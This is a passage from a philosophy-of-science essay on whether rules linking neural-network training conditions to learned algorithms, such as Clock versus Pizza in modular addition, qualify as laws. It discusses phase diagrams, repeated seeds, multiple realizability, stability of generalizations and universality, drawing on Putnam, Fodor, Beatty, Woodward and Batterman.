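A phase diagram with one run per cell cannot distinguish a jagged boundary from one where the random seed decides the outcome. Fitting a smooth curve through many single runs, as Zhong and colleagues did, can recover the odds of each outcome if they change smoothly with the conditions, but only repeated runs can check that assumption. Repeated runs are manageable on a coarser grid, since the 7,560 runs that Pracher and colleagues used, one per cell, would cover an 18 × 21 grid with 20 seeds per cell. A coarse grid with few seeds could locate the boundary first, leaving most of the runs for the cells around it.

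Each cell should give the number of seeds and how many runs received each label, including the runs that fit none. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 seeds produce 22 Clocks, 6 Pizzas and 12 networks that the diagnostics cannot classify. Dropping the 12 gives 79 percent Clocks, but the true share could be anywhere from 55 to 85 percent, even before allowing for chance. The exclusion rate should be reported for each cell rather than once for the whole diagram, because the share of unclassified runs can change along an axis, as it did with the attention rate in modular addition.

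The diagnostic must also allow for the answer "none of these". The study of three induction circuits reduced each trained network to one circuit at a time and labelled the network by the circuit whose version had the lowest loss. This method always assigns a label, even if all three versions perform badly or two are nearly tied. Publishing the three losses alongside the label would reveal such cases.

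Qin and colleagues' way of reporting results across seeds is close to a good model. They report the share of 50 seeds that score above 95 or below 5 percent, which they call the *rule commitment ratio*, and a measure of how much the scores swing during training. A phase diagram should show the share above 95 percent and the share below 5 percent separately, because the combined ratio is the same whether every run in a cell learns the linear rule or every run learns the hierarchical rule. The diagram should also state when training stopped and, ideally, show the labels at an earlier checkpoint, so that readers can tell settled runs from slow ones.

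## Whether the rule of selection is itself a law

Even a phase diagram with enough seeds in every cell describes only the set-up in which researchers drew it. Its wider value depends on whether claims of the form "these conditions produce this algorithm" hold for other networks. One argument concludes that they do, and that a general science of neural networks should therefore consist of such claims:

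1. Networks that compute the same function can use different algorithms.
2. A description of the algorithm in one of these networks therefore need not hold for the others.
3. A claim of the form "under conditions C, training produces algorithm A" does carry over to other networks.
4. A science should build on claims that carry over.
5. So the proper object of general claims about neural networks is the mapping from training conditions to algorithms, not any single algorithm.

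A claim carries over if it is a *stable generalization*, one that keeps holding when background conditions change over a stated range.

### Pain, money and modular addition

Philosophers call the idea behind the first two steps *multiple realizability*. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, used it against the view that pain is a physical state of the brain. That view requires a single physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain can be in. It requires the same for every other psychological state, so it fails if, for example, hunger has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses. A defender could count "one correlate or the other" as a single state, but Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc. Calling "Clock or Pizza" the mechanism of modular addition would be the same move.

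Fodor (1974) extended the point to whole sciences in *Special Sciences*. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good. People can pay with strings of shells, banknotes or signed cheques, so a physical description of all payments would be "wildly disjunctive". Fodor concludes that economics can have laws about payments even though payments have nothing interesting in common physically.

Fodor's economist ignores what money is made of, but a rule of selection has to predict which algorithm a network learns. The economic counterpart would be a rule that predicts when a society pays in shells, banknotes or cheques. Nothing in Fodor's case for economic laws suggests that such a rule exists, so the third step of the argument about networks needs its own support.

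Fodor also gives a reason to doubt that a phase diagram is a single law. Sunlight on green plants makes carbohydrates, and friction makes heat, but he denies that "sunlight or friction causes carbohydrates or heat" is a law. A phase diagram might likewise be several laws, one for each region. But it contains more than Fodor's combined sentence, because it pairs each value of a selector with an outcome and locates the point where the outcome changes.

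### How different the algorithms are

The clearest phase boundaries separate networks that compute different functions, such as memorizing and generalizing networks, so they are not cases of multiple realizability. In the cases that fit the first step exactly, such as Clock and Pizza, researchers dispute whether the algorithms differ at all.

The first step is easier to defend as the claim that networks can fit the same training data equally well using different algorithms. Few researchers would deny this, and the argument would no longer depend on multiple realizability, for which the evidence is disputed. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that this evidence is much weaker than philosophers have assumed. Even Putnam noted that octopuses and mammals evolved virtually identical eyes from different kinds of cells.

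Large networks may converge in a similar way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reviews evidence that image generators with different architectures produce near-identical images from the same noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also become more alike as the models improve. If this convergence extends to algorithms, large networks might all learn the same one under most conditions. A rule of selection would then be true, but the conditions it describes would rarely change the outcome. However, Simon and colleagues warn that the apparent convergence depends on how one measures similarity, and similar representations do not guarantee similar algorithms. Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both place the numbers on circles but add them with different algorithms.

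The number of algorithms on a map also depends on the rule for calling two algorithms the same, as the dispute over Clock and Pizza shows. Examining the network does not settle which rule to use, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also found that one algorithm can match several different parts of a network's internal activity. A defender can reply that every map states its diagnostic and that, given the diagnostic, where a boundary falls is a matter of fact. This is a good reply, but the law is then about diagnostic values, and researchers have to argue separately that these values track algorithms.

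*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to compare two networks without first describing either algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if their implementations are equivalent. This would also help researchers avoid choosing the candidate algorithms in advance, a step the paper calls "highly ad hoc". One could train networks across a grid of training conditions, group them by equivalence and check whether the boundaries between groups match the existing ones. The result would still depend on what counts as an equivalent implementation.

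*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the hope that interpreting one model could offer insight into many, which the second step contradicts. One reason to accept the second step comes from Rosenberg, a philosopher of biology, who argues that different realizers of one function will in the long run differ causally by enough to obstruct empirical laws. Jaegwon Kim similarly objects that multiply realized kinds do not support induction. For example, a law about how "networks that add" respond to losing all but one circle would be false, because Clock and Pizza networks fail in different ways. But some features do carry over, such as neurons that respond in waves, so the second step holds for detailed descriptions but not for every description.

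### How much stability a law needs

Woodward holds in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalization can explain things without being a law if it is *invariant*. This means it would still hold under a relevant class of changes, especially interventions, in which someone sets one variable and observes another. An invariant generalization can have exceptions outside its domain, and invariance comes in degrees. By this standard, some rules of selection already explain something. For example, Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, and their networks' predictions changed with it.

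A generalization can survive such interventions and still depend heavily on its setting, so *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* treats stability under changes in background conditions separately. These conditions are roughly all the factors that are not causally between the cause and its effect. Network width is a background condition for the rule that more training chains lead a network to generalize, but memorization speed is not, because extra chains work by slowing memorization. Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, treats independence from background conditions as the mark of a law.

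In *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, Mitchell proposes replacing the choice between law and accident with several scales, including stability, strength and degree of abstraction. Stability is how widely the conditions behind a relation hold, and strength is how firmly those conditions fix the result. Evidence against a rule of selection can bear on either of these. When the boundary between algorithms moves with the network's width, the rule has limited stability. When networks that differ only in their seeds learn different algorithms, the rule has limited strength, even if the odds of each algorithm are the same in every laboratory.

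Lange rejects such scales in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, arguing that a law's invariance differs from an accident's in kind, not in degree. On Woodward's and Mitchell's views, but not on Lange's, a rule of selection comes closer to being a law each time it survives a change of architecture. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement, but the argument for rules of selection needs only stable generalizations, which both sides accept.

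### Boundaries that move

Published boundaries often move when researchers change a condition that the diagram omits, such as width on Markov chains or weight decay in regression. The obvious remedy is to add that condition to C.

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, Beatty (1995) examines the same remedy in biology. He argues that biology has no laws of its own, because evolution produced biological regularities and can undo them. Mendel's first law, for instance, states that half of an organism's gametes (eggs or sperm) carry one gene of each pair and half carry the other. But genes influence this ratio, so natural selection can change it, and in many species some pairs divide unevenly. Critics of Beatty suggest restricting the law to organisms of a suitable type, so that those with uneven ratios fall outside the law and don't contradict it.

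Beatty accepts that enough restrictions could make a generalization about genes free of exceptions. But the closer it comes to listing every chemical step, the more it belongs to chemistry rather than biology. This problem is extreme in neural network training. If C lists the architecture, data, optimizer and seed, the claim "under C, training produces A" is safe, but it only states the result of a calculation. Simon and colleagues point out that the learning process is fully visible because its equations are explicit.

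Beatty requires laws to be empirically true, not just mathematically true, so a claim that specified every training condition would not qualify, because its result would follow mathematically. Sober's use of "law" leaves open whether laws are empirical, so it would admit theorems about training, such as the proof of the order in which networks learn irreps. A useful rule of selection mentions only a few conditions, and its empirical content is that the others do not matter within the stated range.

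Beatty's other objection is that evolution can produce different results from the same starting point under the same pressures. For example, Bergmann's rule is that warm-blooded animals tend to be larger in cooler climates, because a larger body loses heat more slowly. Some species are exceptions because they keep warm with thicker fur or by burrowing instead. Beatty takes the idea of replaying evolution from Stephen Jay Gould, who compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently every time it was played.

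Near a phase boundary, changing the seed can likewise change which algorithm a network learns. But researchers can rerun training, hundreds of times if necessary, and count the results. They can therefore state a rule of selection as odds, whereas Beatty's biologist can say only that other outcomes were possible. This meets Beatty's objection as long as the odds are stable, but few experiments have checked whether they hold across set-ups.

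A moving boundary can also follow a rule of its own. Simon and colleagues give the example of a fluid in a pipe, which flows smoothly at low speed and becomes turbulent at high speed. The critical speed differs between pipes and fluids, but it depends on a single quantity, the *Reynolds number*:

density × speed × pipe diameter ÷ viscosity.

Flow in pipes usually becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of around 2,300. For water, this means a speed of about 23 centimetres per second in a pipe one centimetre wide and 2.3 centimetres per second in a pipe ten centimetres wide. The boundary therefore moves with pipe width when plotted against speed alone, but stays in place when plotted against the Reynolds number.

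Some boundaries in networks behave like this. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the ratio of tasks to dimensions has the same role as the Reynolds number, and Nguyen and Reddy calculated how the boundary they studied moves with context length.

Simon and colleagues describe a similar success with learning rates. Under the standard way of setting up a transformer, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. The *maximal update parameterization* scales the learning rate and starting weights with width according to fixed exponents, which keeps the best base learning rate nearly constant. The same theory includes a rule of selection for infinitely wide networks, which is that any scaling under which training neither stalls nor diverges either freezes the features or lets them change. This rule distinguishes lazy from rich training but does not specify which algorithm a rich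 network learns.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment of Zhong and colleagues with the width-adjusted set-up to see whether the boundary between Clock and Pizza still moves with width. If it stayed in place, its dependence on width would be a by-product of how the original experiment scaled the weights and learning rate.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories train transformers on M tasks, and their networks first generalize and later memorize. Laboratory A uses a width of 128 and finds that the switch happens at step 50 × M². Laboratory B uses a width of 512 and finds that it happens at step 800 × M². If the step of the switch is plotted against M on logarithmic axes, the two results are parallel straight lines. Have the laboratories found the same law?

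Laboratories A and B have found two different rules for predicting what a particular network will do. With 100 tasks, the network switches from generalizing to memorizing at step 500,000 in laboratory A and at step 8 million in laboratory B. After a million steps, A's network memorizes while B's still generalizes.

Physicists would describe a similar result as one law. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes the standard case. Above a critical temperature, which is 647 kelvin for water and about 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide, a fluid no longer separates into liquid and vapour. When each fluid's temperature and density are divided by their critical values, the curves of liquid and vapour density against temperature coincide for eight different fluids. Water at 582 kelvin then corresponds to carbon dioxide at 274 kelvin, since each is at 90 percent of its critical temperature.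 Magnets follow the same law near their critical temperature, with magnetization in place of the difference between liquid and vapour density.

If the same holds for the laboratories, the law is that the change comes at step c × M², where c is a constant of the set-up, like a critical temperature. A third laboratory could test this by measuring the boundary for one number of tasks, calculating c and predicting the boundary for other numbers. The laboratories might also find a rule for c. B's network is four times as wide and its constant is sixteen times as large (800 compared with 50), which would fit a c that grows with the square of the width. A width of 256 should then give a constant of 200. If it did, c would not need to be measured separately for each width.

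Two boundaries can also look alike by chance. Any two sloping straight lines on ordinary axes can be made to coincide by shifting and stretching, so a second nearly straight boundary between Clock and Pizza would be weak evidence for a common law. The exponent 2 is better evidence because stretching the axes does not change it. The equation of Wurgaft and colleagues is stronger evidence than the straight boundary but weaker than the exponent, because its form held for every map but a single measurement could not fix its three constants.

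Batterman also describes a stricter test, which he takes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Two systems belong to the same *universality class* if one can change the forces inside the first into those of the second without altering the behaviour near the critical point, apart from rescaling the variables. The laboratories could apply this test by changing A's set-up into B's one setting at a time. They have one law if the boundary only shifts and stretches along the way, but two if a phase disappears, as one does in Markov-chain networks when the chains have only two states.

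Philosophers disagree about why such a law would hold. Batterman explains it by showing that the differences between the systems are irrelevant to their shared behaviour. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, replies that the physicists' explanations work by identifying properties the systems have in common. For the laboratories, the common property might be a competition in which memorizing slows down as tasks are added while generalizing does not. Physicists also know that a system's number of dimensions and the symmetry of its ordered state determine its class. Researchers don't know the corresponding properties for networks, and Simon and colleagues list the universality classes of learned representations as an open question.

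### Why build on what carries over

The fourth step of the argument, that a science should build on claims that carry over, favors some scientific traditions over others. Beatty traces the search for as few mechanisms as possible to Newton, who advised assigning the same causes to the same effects. Many biologists accept several mechanisms for one kind of phenomenon and argue about what share of cases each one covers. Beatty calls these *relative significance* disputes. A phase diagram with repeated seeds suits such a dispute because it shows what share of networks learn each algorithm and how that share changes.

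A science built on rules of selection still needs to study individual mechanisms. Fodor thinks the point of reduction is to show how physical mechanisms make events conform to the laws of the higher-level science. Similarly, the rule linking attention rate to algorithm depends on reverse-engineering a Clock and a Pizza, since otherwise nobody could label networks by the algorithm they learned. People who want to know what one particular model is doing also need its mechanism, whether or not it carries over to other models. Simon and colleagues take a similar position, comparing their proposed theory of training to the theory of evolution, which helps biologists make sense of the organisms they study.

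The evidence comes almost entirely from small networks trained on tasks that researchers designed, which limits how far any of these rules generalizes. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and nearly every phase diagram of algorithms describes such a case. On Woodward's account, a generalization may hold within a domain and fail outside it, so a rule for small transformers on Markov chains can still be a good rule. But the argument's conclusion is about neural networks in general, and it does not follow from rules with such narrow domains.

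### What the stable object could be

The stable object the argument requires could be the phase diagram, the competition or trade-off that produces it, or the abstract class the algorithms belong to.

| Candidate | What has stayed the same | What has changed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase diagram | The four phases of Markov-chain networks, under most changes to architecture and data | The positions of the boundaries, by up to a factor of sixteen | Why the boundaries are where they are |
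| Competition or trade-off | The form of one equation across 72 maps | The equation's constants, which depend on the map | Algorithms that nobody has proposed |
| Abstract algorithm class | Wave-like neurons and about log n frequencies in deeper networks | The number of frequencies in one-layer networks with one-hot inputs | Which member of the class a network learns |

The abstract class is probably the most stable of the three, and it can be lawful even if chance determines which algorithm within it a network learns. *Laws of biological design* (2010) argues similarly against Beatty, using the example of spherical viruses. Their shells consist of 60T protein subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² for whole numbers h and k, so a shell can have 60, 180 or 240 subunits but not 120. The paper counts this as a law of biology, even if spherical viruses evolved by accident. The irreps of a group restrict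 networks in a similar way. A network that composes permutations of five objects by multiplying representations has only seven irreps available. But such a law specifies the possible outcomes without linking them to training conditions, so it can't be the rule of selection.

The phase diagram does make that link, but the only part of it that carries over is which phases exist and in what order they appear. That is too vague to predict what a given network will learn.

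An account of the competition could be tied to training conditions, as the diagram is, but be more stable, because it can predict where a boundary will move. It did so when Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's formation. But their formula for when the head forms failed in some set-ups. The account based on a trade-off between loss and complexity is also incomplete. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether training minimizes any precise notion of complexity and, if so, which one.

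Nguyen and Reddy make the strongest case that the competition is what stays stable. They derived how their boundary moves from the speed at which an MLP memorizes on its own, without fitting the exponent to the boundary itself. A law should give predictions of this kind, though this one covers only a single task and a one-layer network.
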